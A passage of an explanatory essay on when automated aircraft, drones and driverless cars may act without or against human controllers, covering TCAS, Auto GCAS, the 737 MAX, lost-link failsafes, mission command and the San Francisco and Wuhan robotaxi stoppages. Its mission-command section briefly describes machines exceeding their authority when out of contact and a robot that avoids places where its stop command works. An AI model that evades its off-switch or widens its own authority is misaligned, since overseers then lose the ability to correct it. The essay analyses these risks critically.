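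Ladkin was clearly right about a different flaw, which was in how TCAS reversed its instructions. A reversal might have saved both aircraft once they were descending together, but the software allowed one only if, among other conditions, the aircraft were more than 100 feet apart in the new direction. These two descended almost level with each other, so they never met that condition, even though this was the situation that most needed a reversal. Version 7.1 of the software, published in 2008, allows reversals in more of these situations.

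A European Commission regulation (2025) requires large turbine-powered aeroplanes to carry either that version or a newer system, ACAS Xa. It exempts unmanned aircraft, which have their own contingency plans for losing contact with the ground.

### Taking control from a fighter pilot

Some fighter jets have systems that go further than TCAS and act without the pilot. In 2014, the US Air Force began using the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on its F-16s. It is mainly meant to save pilots who pass out in hard turns or lose track of where the ground is.

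The software repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled its wings level and pulled up at about 5 g, five times the force of gravity. It compares this escape path with a stored map of the terrain. If the path still clears the ground by a set margin, the software does nothing. When the margin is about to disappear, it carries out the manoeuvre and then returns control to the pilot.

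A rough calculation shows how late this can be. Ignoring the time needed to roll, the height an aircraft loses while pulling out of a dive is about:

v²(1 − cos θ) / a

Here v is the speed, θ is the angle of the dive and a is the upward acceleration that remains after gravity, about 40 metres per second squared in a 5 g pull-up. A jet diving at 250 metres per second and 30 degrees loses about 210 metres during the pull-up. If the margin were 50 metres, the software could leave the pilot alone until the jet was 260 metres above flat ground, about two seconds from impact. A pilot who was awake and meant to pull out would normally have started by then.

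The designers deliberately made the system trigger late. Their priorities were, in order, to do no harm, not to interfere with the pilot, and to prevent collisions. A system that pulled the aircraft up during ordinary low flying would be dangerous in combat, and pilots would switch it off. Pilots can also override the manoeuvre.

By 2019, the Air Force credited Auto GCAS with saving at least seven pilots. In one 2016 case, a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a hard turn, and the F-16 went into a steep dive. The instructor, in another aircraft, repeatedly radioed the student to recover. The remote command was correct, but the student was unconscious and couldn't carry it out, and Auto GCAS pulled the aircraft up.

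A count of saves omits unnecessary interventions, so it doesn't fully measure the system's performance. But these cases are stronger evidence than most safety records, because there is little doubt about what an unconscious pilot's aircraft would have done otherwise. Auto GCAS resembles a safety envelope that can move the machine as well as restrict it. It is also an example of runtime assurance, in which a simple, checked monitor takes over when the machine is about to cross a limit.

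### The 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX had software called MCAS that could push the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high relative to the oncoming air, which can make a wing lose lift. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. Boeing had not described MCAS in the pilots' manuals.

On 29 October 2018, the sensor on Lion Air Flight 610 read about 20 degrees too high, so MCAS pushed the nose down. The pilots used the switches on their control columns to bring it back up, and a few seconds later MCAS pushed it down again. This happened more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, another false reading triggered MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, and 157 people died.

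One sensor isn't enough for software that reacts to a rare danger. Suppose an aircraft's nose is dangerously high on one flight in a million, and a sensor falsely indicates this on one flight in 100,000. Software that relies on a single sensor would then be wrong in 10 of every 11 activations. If two sensors have to agree and they fail independently, the software would be wrong in only about one activation in 10,000. The improvement is smaller if the same ice or bird strike can affect both sensors.

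MCAS also had no effective limit on how far it could push in total. Each push had a maximum size, but when the pilots corrected it, the software reset and could push again. MCAS did not use their repeated corrections as evidence that the sensor reading was wrong, though they were good evidence of it.

Pilots could stop MCAS by cutting power to the motor it used, but first they had to work out what was happening while several other warnings were going off. The Ethiopian crew cut the power but then couldn't turn the manual wheel against the force of the air at high speed. They restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

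Boeing's revised software compares the readings from both angle-of-attack sensors and switches MCAS off if they disagree by more than 5.5 degrees. MCAS now pushes the nose down only once each time it gets too high, and never by more than the pilots can counteract by pulling back on the column.

### When onboard priority is safe

A short deadline justifies acting without permission only if the onboard system has good evidence. The MAX pilots had little time, but MCAS made their situation worse. A robot that takes control from its remote operator should therefore check the hazard with a second, independent sensor, and its designers need to decide what happens when the sensors disagree. A delivery robot can often stop in that case, while for MCAS the choice was to leave the aircraft to the pilots.

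A robot can usually brake for a box without information about what other robots will do, but it needs that information to swerve. Two delivery robots that meet head-on pass safely if each moves to its own right. If a remote operator then orders one of them to go left, both end up on the same side of the pavement, as the Tupolev and the Boeing ended up at the same height. Robots that dodge each other need a shared rule or an exchange of messages, and the operator shouldn't be able to reverse either robot's move until they have passed.

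The onboard side should also return control once the danger has passed. A crew that has followed an RA returns to the controller's instructions when TCAS announces "clear of conflict", and Auto GCAS returns control to the pilot after the pull-up. If a robot has to override the same operator several times in a minute, it should treat this as a sign that its own sensor may be faulty. If it can stop safely, it should do so and ask for a check instead of overriding the operator again.

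Finally, the remote controller must be told at once when the robot stops following commands. The Zurich controller depended on a spoken report that came too late and went unheard. A robot can send that message automatically as soon as it starts to brake or swerve, and the operator's screen can block conflicting commands until the manoeuvre is over.

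## Lost links in drones: what silence should mean

An airline crew can tell the controller when it is following its collision-avoidance system, but a drone with a lost link can't send its operator any message. From on board, the silence looks much the same whether the operator switched off the ground station or flew the drone out of range, a cable came loose, or someone is jamming the signal. The drone can't wait indefinitely for the cause to become clear, because staying in the air drains its battery.

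Operators usually program a plan before take-off for the onboard software to carry out if the link fails. The drone then follows its operator's earlier instruction, which helps only if that instruction still suits the place where the link fails.

### From heartbeat to planned action

Most lost-link systems follow the same sequence:

1. The ground station regularly sends a heartbeat, a short message whose arrival shows that the link works.
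2. If no heartbeat arrives for a set time, called the timeout, the autopilot declares a lost link.
3. The drone waits, usually by hovering or circling, in case the link comes back.
4. If the silence continues, the drone carries out its planned action. It may keep holding, return to a chosen point, land or end the flight on purpose.
5. When the link comes back, a further rule determines when the operator's commands count again.

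Users can adjust nearly every step. *GCS Failsafe*, a guide to the widely used open-source autopilot ArduPilot, lists doing nothing, landing at once and two kinds of return as options for multicopters. A copter can also continue a programmed mission or finish a landing it has already begun. For underwater vehicles, the default timeout is five seconds. ArduPilot's failsafe stays inactive if no ground station has ever connected, since silence is then normal.

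By default, PX4, another open-source autopilot, responds to most failures by first holding position. According to PX4's *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration*, this gives the user time to notice the problem and override the planned action.

Ending the flight is the last resort, and it shouldn't depend on a command from the ground. The ATSB, Australia's transport accident investigator, describes a British case in which a pilot lost control of an unmanned aircraft and used a kill switch meant to end the flight immediately, but it had no effect. The aircraft climbed to about 8,000 feet, entering airspace where airliners wait to land at Gatwick. When its battery ran out, it fell into a field about 40 metres from occupied houses. A separate onboard device that ended the flight at the edge of the permitted area wouldn't have needed a signal from the pilot.

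### How long to wait

A long timeout leaves the drone acting on an outdated order, while a short one makes it abandon flights because of brief dropouts. PX4 advises keeping the timeout for manual control short, because the vehicle keeps flying on the pilot's last input until the time runs out.

Suppose a drone flies at 15 metres per second and its link drops out 20 times an hour, for an average of one second. If the lengths of the dropouts follow an exponential distribution, the number per hour that last longer than a timeout of T seconds is:

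20 × e^(−T)

| Timeout | Distance flown on the last command | Needless aborts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 15 m | 7.4 an hour |
| 2 s | 30 m | 2.7 an hour |
| 5 s | 75 m | One every 7.4 hours |
| 10 s | 150 m | One every 1,100 hours |

These numbers are only illustrative. In practice, a drone that has flown behind a hill may stay out of contact until it moves.

Separating the timeout from the waiting period avoids much of this trade-off. With a half-second timeout followed by a five-second hold, the same drone flies only 7.5 metres on the old command, plus its braking distance, and aborts needlessly about once every 12 hours. It also pauses briefly about 12 times an hour, which is easier for a hovering drone than for a fixed-wing aircraft that has to circle. PX4 suggests a longer hold for long-range flights, where brief losses are common.

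Silence is also a weaker reason to trigger a failsafe when nobody was using the link to steer. In 2014, ArduPilot's developers discussed a proposal to trigger the failsafe after five seconds without contact, even if the user had not been flying the copter through the ground station. Mackay (2014), in *Copter GCS failsafe*, worried that a user who connected the telemetry link and later unplugged it would see the copter unexpectedly turn for home or land. A drone can allow for this by using a longer timeout when nobody is steering. The Vapor 55, a 25-kilogram drone helicopter, waits 10 seconds when flying a programmed route but only 2 seconds when a pilot is steering.

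### Why commands need an expiry time

After a Velos V3 drone crashed in Wales in March 2025, its manufacturer tested what happened when the radio link failed. The system held the last value on every control channel until the link returned, according to *Velos V3* (2026) by the AAIB, Britain's air accident investigator. The AAIB thinks interference, rather than a complete loss of signal, probably caused the crash, which would mean the held values weren't to blame. But a system that holds its last command still needs a separate limit on how long it does so.

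A stale order can also arrive after the drone has stopped. Suppose an operator orders a hovering drone to descend into a garden, but the link fails before the order gets through. A relay stores the order for 40 seconds, and during that time a child walks into the garden. When the link returns, the relay delivers the order and the drone descends towards the child. If the order had expired after one second, the drone would have discarded it and stayed where it was.

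A timestamp works only if the clocks on the ground and in the air agree. Alternatively, the drone can number its status messages, and the ground station can copy the latest number into every command. If a command contains the number 4,817, the drone checks its own clock to see how long ago it sent that message. The command must be newer than the message, so this method can overestimate the command's age but never underestimate it, and any error makes the drone more cautious.

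Different commands need different time limits. A joystick movement is out of date within a fraction of a second, but a new destination may stay valid for the whole flight. A late order to hold position is usually worth obeying, because an unnecessary pause does little harm. Obeying a late order to cut the motors is more dangerous, because the drone may fall on someone.

The operator also needs to know whether a command took effect. ATSB's *Collision with terrain involving Lockheed Martin Stalker XE VTOL UAS* (2017) describes an October 2016 accident in Victoria, Australia, in which the drone's operator selected "abort" while the link was down. The operator expected the ground station to keep sending the command until the aircraft acknowledged it, but the ground station didn't, and the operator couldn't select "abort" again after the link returned. If commands expire, the operator's screen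 should show which ones have expired and offer them again.

### When the planned action makes things worse

The Stalker's lost-link plan was sound, but another piece of software interfered with it. The aircraft had climbed straight up above its ground antenna, into a gap in the antenna's coverage, and lost the link 80 seconds after launch. Two seconds later, the autopilot correctly ordered it to return to the launch point and land. One second after that, a coding error produced another command, which kept the aircraft hovering and locked the operator out even after the link was restored. Sending "abort" again might have had no effect.

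Hovering was not a safe state for this aircraft. Its designers had built the wiring to supply climb power for two minutes and tested it for three. After 11 minutes, a connector overheated and failed, and the aircraft fell. A simple onboard timer could have triggered a landing after two minutes, provided the faulty software couldn't cancel it.

The Vapor 55's software followed its plan, but the plan was wrong. On 27 September 2016, a pilot was flying one of these drones manually over a beach at Ballina, New South Wales, about 4 kilometres from an airport. While preparing the flight, the pilot had loaded an image of the area and entered coordinates for two of its corners. One corner kept the ground station's default setting, the northern hemisphere, which distorted the map. The pilot then placed the "home" point by dragging an icon on that map. The point looked right on the screen, but it was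 in the Coral Sea, about 1,200 kilometres to the north.

The error had no effect for the first seven minutes because the pilot was steering. When the link failed at a height of 124 feet, the drone climbed a little and flew towards the Coral Sea. It didn't respond to the joystick, which the software ignores in home mode. The pilot lost sight of the drone, and an extensive search didn't find it. The pilot remembered trying the "hold" command, but the ground station's data contained no record of the command.

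ATSB's *Loss of control involving remotely piloted aircraft Pulse Aerospace Vapor 55* (2017) is unclear about the timing. It says that the drone used the manual-mode delay of 2 seconds before homing, but in its account of the flight, 30 seconds passed between the loss of signal and the switch to home mode.

Almost any other planned action would have been better. The drone's last recorded position was about 165 metres from the start, so landing or hovering there would have kept it within easy reach, though landing could have endangered people on the beach. Drone software should also reject any return point that the aircraft can't reach, a check that could have caught the mistake before take-off. The Vapor 55 can fly for at most an hour, so it would have had to travel at 1,200 kilometres per hour to get home.

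The take-off point would have been a safer default here, because the drone had recorded it correctly by satellite navigation. But a drone doesn't always record its take-off point. In 2021, a British pilot helping with a police search launched a small Parrot drone before it had picked up a satellite signal, so it never stored the location. The AAIB found that the return function therefore had no destination. The drone lost contact, drifted in the wind and landed automatically. It was found undamaged the next day, about 5 kilometres away.

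### When the link comes back

The operator may not be ready to steer when the link returns. The joystick may still be where the pilot left it, and the drone may have moved a long way since the last picture. ArduPilot's *Rover Failsafes*, written for ground vehicles, requires the user to operate the mode switch before taking control again. The rule for aeroplanes running the same software is less strict. According to ArduPilot's *Plane Failsafe Function*, if the pilot changed the mode on the transmitter during the outage, the aircraft enters that mode when the signal returns. A pilot who tried several modes in a panic could then reconnect in an unwanted one.

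Requiring a fresh command is safer as long as the planned action is going well. It adds a delay of a second or two, which matters more if the drone is flying towards the wrong home point.

The link may also be unreliable after it returns. The Velos drone in Wales had two radio failures early in its flight, and both cleared automatically. After another failure, it headed for a programmed rally point and began to land. The pilot told it to resume the mission. Soon afterwards, 10 of its 12 control channels recorded values that the pilot's control unit can't send. The motor channel, for example, read 875, when its lowest valid setting was 1,100. The motors lost power and the aircraft fell.

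A heartbeat timer doesn't detect this kind of failure if messages keep arriving. Software can catch some of these failures by discarding impossible values and treating a burst of them as a lost link. Repeated dropouts also suggest that more may follow in the next few minutes. After three in one flight, it would have been better to complete the landing, even though the connection seemed to be working again.

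### Plans that other people can rely on

Other pilots and air traffic controllers need to know where a silent drone will go. In the United States, a drone with a transponder can signal a lost link with the code 7400, and controllers then expect it to follow the procedure programmed for that flight. This favours a simple plan set in advance. An onboard model that picks a landing site during the flight may find a better one than the operator would have, but controllers can't clear other aircraft from a route that nobody knows beforehand.

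The FAA proposed new rules, known as Part 108, on 7 August 2025 for drones that fly beyond their operators' sight. Most would fly at or below 400 feet, and some could weigh up to 1,320 pounds with their load. FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet* sets out what operators would have to do about communications:

- Get approval for the area where they fly, and ensure adequate coverage there.
- Have procedures for losing communication with the drone.
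- Report any loss of control or communication to the FAA.

The fact sheet doesn't specify a timeout or a planned action. That flexibility makes sense, because landing at once may be the best response over farmland but the worst over a motorway. But procedures alone wouldn't have prevented the Ballina flyaway. The manufacturer's pre-flight procedure already included verifying the lost-communication home point, and the pilot reported checking the coordinates. The reporting duty could be more useful if the FAA also collected data on what each drone did after losing contact, since a count of lost links doesn't show whether the plans worked.

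Under the proposal, drones would also automatically detect and avoid other aircraft that broadcast their position. This can keep working during a lost link if the equipment is on board. Aircraft that don't broadcast are a harder case, because in many places their pilots would have to give way to the drone. More than half of the roughly 3,100 public comments discussed right of way, and the FAA asked for more comments on it in January 2026, according to the FAA's *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2026). A pilot who has to avoid a drone that has lost its link needs to see it and predict its path.

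The FAA's Part 108 rule was not final in early December 2026. Ryan (2026) reported in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* on 3 December that the White House office that reviews regulations had been examining it since 10 July. The legal deadline for the final rule was 7 December.

### Acting on a commander's intent

Civil lost-link plans usually name an action, such as "return home". Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, propose that military machines instead act on a purpose. They borrow the idea from mission command, in which a commander explains what to achieve and within what limits, and subordinates decide how. They argue for this partly because an enemy will try to break any link a machine depends on, and a machine that can make local decisions is harder to disable.

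In one fictional example, an uncrewed ground vehicle carries an unconscious soldier to surgery. The commander tells it to put concealment ahead of speed. It must notify the commander and make a recommendation if leaving the planned route adds more than 5 percent to the travel time. Dust clouds later make the vehicle easier to spot, so it slows down, which adds 2 to 3 percent. This is within its authority, and it sends a short message to say so.

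Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the detour adds 7 percent. The vehicle reports this, but the message doesn't get through. The vehicle infers that the commander wanted to save the soldier, stay hidden and avoid delay, so it relaxes the limit and takes the detour immediately. The commander learns of the detour when the vehicle is partway through it, and approves.

The decision seems right in this case. On a one-hour trip, the limit is 3 minutes and the detour takes 4 minutes 12 seconds, so the vehicle exceeds its authority by 72 seconds. Waiting beside the tree for a signal could easily take longer, and the soldier might die.

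If a drone may exceed a limit without permission only when its commander is out of reach, losing the link gives it more authority. An enemy can therefore loosen the drone's limits by jamming it. A drone that learns from experience might even come to prefer routes with poor coverage, much as Carey's faulty robot avoids places where its stop command works. The limits also loosen just when nobody can see whether the drone has misunderstood its purpose.

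Hepworth and colleagues give this worry some support themselves. In their table of mission-command principles, they rate both commander's intent and disciplined initiative as only partly applicable to machines, and the vehicle's decision depends on both. They also accept that a machine is more likely to misinterpret its orders and exceed its bounds in complex surroundings. The commander's approval is weak evidence that the method works, because Hepworth and colleagues wrote the story and the detour was already under way when the approval came.

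The order is also ambiguous, because telling the vehicle to "notify" the commander could mean reporting a detour or asking permission for it. The paper treats the 5 percent as a limit on the vehicle's authority, but a human driver might reasonably have read it as a reporting threshold. A machine shouldn't have to resolve that ambiguity while it is out of contact.

The commander could set two limits before departure, for example 5 percent with a link and 10 percent without one. If the only way around added more than 10 percent, the vehicle would drive back to the last place where it had a signal and request instructions. It would still have more freedom out of contact, but the commander would have chosen how much, and jamming couldn't increase it.

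This is closer to an earlier version of the idea. Hepworth and colleagues credit Devitt with introducing the term "meaningful human command" in 2023 and describe Devitt's model as a set of well-bounded actions approved in advance. The inspiration was the advance care directive, in which patients record the treatment they want in case they later can't speak for themselves.

### Weapons out of contact

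A wrong attack can kill bystanders, which is far more serious than the few minutes lost to a wrong detour. Under the 2023 version of US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform must not select new targets by itself if communications degrade or fail. Semi-autonomous weapons engage only targets that a person has selected.

The directive also requires weapons to complete an attack within the time and area that their commanders and operators intended. A weapon that can't do so must break off or get further input from the operator. Without a link it can't get that input, so it must break off. The directive doesn't ban weapons that choose their own targets, but most of them need a special senior-level review.

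Jamming gives armies a strong reason to want drones that can finish an attack alone. If a drone needs its operator's video link all the way to the target, a defender only has to jam the link over the last few hundred metres. Some attack drones in Ukraine therefore let the operator mark a target on the screen, and onboard software keeps steering towards it after the link fails.

A person has still chosen the target, so this can fit the directive's rule for lost links. But that choice may be out of date by the time the drone arrives. If a drone flying at 30 metres per second loses contact 600 metres from its target, nobody can call it off for the last 20 seconds. In that time, a bus could pull up beside the target, or the tracking software could switch to a similar vehicle nearby.

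Permission to attack should therefore expire, just as permission to descend into a garden should. The operator could approve one marked target for 20 seconds, within a small area, and the drone would turn away if the time ran out or it lost track of the target. Some attacks would fail as a result, especially under jamming. That is a real military disadvantage, but a longer limit would make the operator's information more likely to be wrong by the time the drone attacked.

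## Stopping as the default on roads

Unlike a plane in flight, a driverless car can stop where it is, so stopping is the usual fail-safe default for road vehicles, the action they take when they have no instruction they can rely on. But other traffic then has to avoid the stopped car, and a fleet running the same software can stop in many places at once, as happened in San Francisco in December 2025 and in Wuhan in March 2026.

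### Three ways to stop

A minimal risk manoeuvre brings a vehicle to a stable stopped state, called the minimal risk condition. The onboard software detects a problem, such as a dead camera or a snowstorm it can't handle. It then works out what the car can still do, picks a manoeuvre within those limits and carries it out. The car stays there until the problem clears or somebody retrieves it.

| Manoeuvre | What must still work | Main danger |
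|---|---|---|
| Stop in lane | Brakes, and enough steering to stay in lane for a few seconds | Traffic from behind, for as long as the car stands there |
| Pull over | Also a view of the next lane and the kerb | Hitting someone the software has missed on the way |
| Drive on to a safe place | Nearly everything, perhaps for minutes | The fault gets worse before the car arrives |

Stopping in lane requires the least from the car, so the car can still do it when most other things have failed, but it leaves the car in the worst place. In February 2026 China's industry ministry proposed rules for Level 3 cars, which drive themselves but can prompt a person in the car to take over. If that person doesn't respond, the car would have to follow a "minimal risk strategy", which can include moving out of the way of traffic before stopping, according to Caixin Global's *China Raises Safety Bar for Level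 3 Autonomous Cars* (2026).

Pulling over can be worse than staying stopped. *萝卜快跑”大规模故障后,自动驾驶牌照被曝暂停发放* (Gioino, 2026) mentions a driverless Cruise taxi that dragged a pedestrian 20 feet in October 2023. Another car had knocked the pedestrian into the taxi's path. The taxi hit the pedestrian and stopped, but its software then tried to pull over with the person still underneath.

The right manoeuvre therefore depends on what has failed. A car that can no longer sense its surroundings should brake. A driverless taxi that has lost only its link can still sense its surroundings, steer and brake, so it can park in a side street or even keep driving until it needs help. A remotely driven car with no automation of its own is in a much worse position, because nobody is driving it once the link fails.

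### Braking when the remote driver disappears

Brettin and colleagues studied that worse case. They rule out driving on, since nobody would be steering, so the only choice left is how hard to brake. Many current designs brake to a standstill immediately. The driver behind gets no warning, because a lost connection can't be seen, unlike a red light or a child in the road.

The researchers estimated how often this could end in a collision, using about 186,000 starting scenes from drone recordings of a straight city street, each with one vehicle following another. They simulated the front vehicle losing its connection and braking. The driver behind reacted after a fixed delay and braked at up to 3.41 metres per second squared. The table shows the share of scenes that ended in a collision. Each range covers two models of how the following driver brakes.

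| Following driver's reaction time | Front car brakes at 3.41 m/s² | Front car brakes at 1.71 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 s | 8–9% | 1% |
| 1.5 s | 27–47% | 6–7% |
| 2.0 s | 49–73% | 19–35% |
| 2.5 s | 65–86% | 37–83% |

These figures are not crash rates, because the simulation doesn't include how often links fail or how often someone is following closely, and many scenes come from the same pair of vehicles a moment apart. The lower rows also describe slow drivers, since one study the paper cites treats two seconds as enough time for the overwhelming majority of people to react. Still, the results make it hard to call an immediate stop safe without checking what is behind.

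A short calculation shows why gentler braking helps so much. Suppose both cars are doing 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second, and the driver behind takes two seconds to react. If both then brake equally hard, the second car needs a gap of:

13.9 × 2 ≈ 28 metres

If the front car brakes half as hard, the second car catches up only until the two speeds match, and the gap it needs is:

½ × 3.41 × 2² ≈ 7 metres

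But the front car now takes 56 metres to stop instead of 28, and about eight seconds instead of four. With nobody steering, it could leave its lane or hit something ahead in that time.

Researchers in Munich have proposed a "free corridor" to address the danger ahead of the car. The operator's screen shows the path the car would follow if the link failed, and the operator must keep that path clear. The car needs some ability to steer itself along it. Brettin and colleagues point out that a long corridor may be impossible to keep clear among parked cars and roadworks, while a short one forces the car to brake hard. A pedestrian can also step into the corridor after the link fails.

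Ordinary driver aids don't fill the gap either. Automatic emergency braking only reduces the harm from an imminent crash, and lane-keeping systems need a driver to supervise them. Germany's regulation on remote driving requires a minimal risk manoeuvre system separate from automatic emergency braking, but doesn't specify what that system must be able to do.

The paper didn't simulate pulling over, so it can't show how much safer that would be. But its argument suggests that a remotely driven car on public roads needs onboard software that can drive unsupervised for at least the few seconds it takes to reach the kerb. That makes remote driving a less attractive shortcut for companies that don't yet have such software.

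### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

A power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco that day and left many traffic lights dark. Waymo (2026) reported in a 30 January filing to the California Public Utilities Commission that 829 of its vehicles spent some time in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m.

Waymo's cars can cross a junction where the traffic signals are out by treating it as a four-way stop. In some cases, though, the software requests confirmation from a remote agent that it is safe and appropriate to proceed, and the car waits for the answer. Answers usually come promptly, and the cars had no notable trouble for the first few hours.

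At about 5 p.m., requests rose far above their usual volume, and the agents took longer to answer. Some cars stood at dark junctions waiting for permission, which added to the congestion. At about 5:55 p.m., Waymo suspended its ride service and stepped up efforts to park its cars or bring them back to the depot.

The fleet logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the area during those 11 hours. In more than 96 percent of them, the car drove on by itself. In the rest, fewer than 64, people had to retrieve it. Waymo knows of two cases in which emergency workers moved cars by hand.

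Waymo cautions that dark signals did not cause all of these stops. Some cars may have been stuck in a congested merge or waiting behind another stopped vehicle. The commission counts a stop only if the car "cannot proceed" without outside help, but Waymo says it can't always tell whether a car needed that help without an expert reviewing each case.

That is a fair objection to treating 1,593 as the number of blocked junctions. But in the 96 percent figure, a car that drove on after 40 minutes counts the same as one that drove on after two. Even if every stop had lasted two minutes, the cars would have stood still for a total of 53 hours. The filing doesn't give the durations, though the commission asked for them.

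Most of these cars were working normally. The onboard software could have crossed many of the junctions, but the designers had made some crossings depend on an answer from remote agents, who were suddenly too busy to give one. This dependence is easy to overlook on an ordinary day, when agents answer promptly.

### How a queue stops a fleet

The filing doesn't give the number of agents on duty or their response times, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose 20 agents each take 30 seconds to answer a request, so together they can answer 40 a minute. Suppose also that in a blackout, every car drives for five minutes, reaches a dark junction that it has to ask an agent about, and waits for the answer.

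With 100 cars, the agents keep up easily and each car waits about half a minute. Beyond about 220 cars they can't keep up, and the average wait in minutes, including the time to answer, becomes:

(number of cars / 40) − 5

| Cars in the blackout | Average wait | Cars standing still at any moment |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5 minutes | 9 |
| 400 | 5 minutes | 200 |
| 800 | 15 minutes | 600 |

If one car waits half a minute at a dark junction, other drivers go round it. But if 600 cars following the same cautious rule wait a quarter of an hour each, they block the junctions and hold up all other traffic, including buses and ambulances. A safety test of one car at one dark junction would not reveal this.

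Congestion can also lengthen the wait by making the pictures more confusing. If an answer takes 45 seconds instead of 30, the wait for 400 cars doubles to 10 minutes. Starting from an empty queue, about 170 of the 400 cars are standing still after 10 minutes, whereas Waymo suspended its service about 55 minutes after requests surged.

### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

The Wuhan failure was more abrupt. On a Tuesday evening, driverless taxis from Baidu's Apollo Go stopped in the middle of roads across the city. Wuhan police began receiving reports at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin Global's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). Early the next day, police said that nobody was injured and that the suspected cause was a system failure.

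Little other official information about the cause is available. On 2 April an employee of the city's transport bureau told reporters that an investigation had begun and that the city would publish its findings, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). On 5 September FintecDaily reported that Apollo Go had still not disclosed what caused the failure or what it had changed.

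Press reports are more detailed but don't always agree. Most put the number of cars at around 100. A Bloomberg story in The Star, *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026), cites Chinese media reports of "more than 100", while DIGITIMES's *百度事故後完成安全審查 中國恢復核發Robotaxi營運許可* (2026) reports hundreds. Internet Info Agency (2026) reported that some cars stood in the main lanes of the Third Ring expressway for more than half an hour and that other vehicles hit them from behind. Gioino puts the longest wait for a trapped passenger at two hours.

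Several reports attribute the stoppage to a lost connection. *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site ifeng, states without citing a source that the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform, which triggered their minimal risk strategy and made them stop where they were. One passenger told a Chinese newspaper that customer service had mentioned a network fault. This fits the same explanation, but the phone agent may not have known the real cause.

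If the explanation is right, Baidu's cars would have had no one to contact, whereas in San Francisco Waymo's agents could still reach the cars and most of the cars eventually received a response. An industry source quoted by FintecDaily compared the two events and said that Waymo's cars had also triggered a minimal risk stop. Waymo says they were waiting for confirmation, which would look the same to a driver stuck behind one.

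The braking simulation ends when the vehicles come to rest, so it leaves out the danger, shown by the reported collisions, that approaching traffic will hit a stopped car. Suppose that 30 vehicles a minute approach a car stopped on an expressway, and that one driver in 10,000 notices it too late. Over half an hour, 900 drivers have to avoid the car, and the chance that one of them hits it is about 9 percent. If 100 cars stopped in similar places, about nine collisions could be expected. Moving the car out of the lane reduces this risk, whereas braking more gently does not.

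### What Chinese regulators did next

On 14 April three national ministries told local authorities to inspect their road tests of automated vehicles, fix any problems and improve their emergency response. The notice, carried in *China Urges Orderly Road Testing of Intelligent Connected Vehicles* (People's Government of Hunan Province, 2026), refers to "recent safety events" without naming Baidu. Reuters' *Robotaxi Incident Prompts China to Recheck Smart Car Road Tests* (2026) links the notice to the Wuhan incident.

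The reported freeze on licences is less certain. Bloomberg reported in late April, citing unnamed sources, that China had stopped issuing new licences for driverless vehicles, which kept companies from adding cars or entering new cities. Reuters couldn't immediately verify this, according to The Standard's *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage*, and the ministries didn't respond to questions. By 24 July, DIGITIMES was reporting that permits had resumed after an industry-wide safety review.

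Apollo Go returned to three Wuhan districts in early August, according to *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026). In October, the carmaker Xpeng said it had received a licence to carry paying passengers in driverless taxis (China Economic Review, *China grants driverless car permits to VW and Xpeng*, 2026).

A new national standard, GB 44721-2026, may matter more in the long run. It takes effect on 1 July 2027 and is mandatory for Level 3 cars and for Level 4 cars, which don't need a person ready to take over. The ministry's summary, in Legal Daily's *《智能网联汽车 自动驾驶系统安全要求》强制性国家标准正式发布* (2026), says the standard sets requirements for when a minimal risk strategy begins and how the car carries it out. TechNode reports that the final text also covers remote assistance.

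According to *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日*, the June draft required the onboard system to find a reasonable course of action by itself when communications are unstable or remote assistance fails. That is the right principle for both cities, but its effect depends on whether "reasonable" includes stopping in a traffic lane, because stopping on an expressway is also an action the onboard system can take by itself.

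### Letting the car proceed alone

The simplest remedy is to let the onboard software cross a dark junction without contacting a remote agent. In the queueing example, if the cars could handle three of every four cases alone, each would send a request once every 20 minutes of driving, and the same 20 agents could just about serve 800 cars.

The new risk is that the software crosses when it shouldn't. A signal can look dark from one side because the lamps facing that side have failed, while drivers on the crossing road still have a green light and don't expect anyone to pull out. A car that treats this as a four-way stop could drive into their path. It could reduce the danger by watching the crossing traffic first. If several vehicles go through without slowing, they probably have a green light, and the car should wait or turn away.

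Rare errors also add up across a fleet. If 400 cars each cross a dark junction every five minutes for six hours, they make 28,800 crossings. At an error rate of one in 10,000, about three of those would be wrong. Whether that is acceptable depends on how bad the errors are and on how often the agents would have erred themselves, which may be no less often if they are tired and working through a long queue.

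Whether a car may proceed without an answer should also depend on what it asked. If it asked about a traffic light that is out and has waited a minute, it could reasonably cross once it sees other traffic taking turns. Applying the same one-minute limit beside a school bus would be dangerous.

### Telling the whole fleet

A fleet operator can also send the same context to every car. Waymo says it can now mark a region as having a blackout, which reduces the number of requests from its cars about dark signals. It has also added an internal alert for sudden increases in these requests so that staff can act sooner. Both changes are sensible, but the filing has no evidence yet of how well they work in another large blackout.

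A context message can be wrong for every car at the same time. Power often returns street by street, so a region marked as having an outage at 5 p.m. may contain working signals by 6. If the message makes cars too likely to classify a signal as dark, sun glare on a working red light could cause several of them to misclassify it. An attacker who could forge the message would also affect the whole fleet at once.

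The message should therefore make the car more likely to act on what its cameras show when they show a dark signal, but a lit signal should always override the message. The message also needs an expiry time, as a drone's commands do. It can't help a car that has lost its link, so it wouldn't have helped in Wuhan if the failure there was in the cloud connection.

Returning the cars to their depots may not help much either, because each car has to cross more dark junctions on the way and may send more requests. Parking each car in the nearest legal space would shorten the queue faster, although the operator would have to collect some of them later.

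### Keeping people in reserve

More agents would shorten the wait. To limit the wait to half a minute for each of 800 cars, the operator in the example would need 73 agents instead of 20, and most of them would have nothing to do on a normal day.

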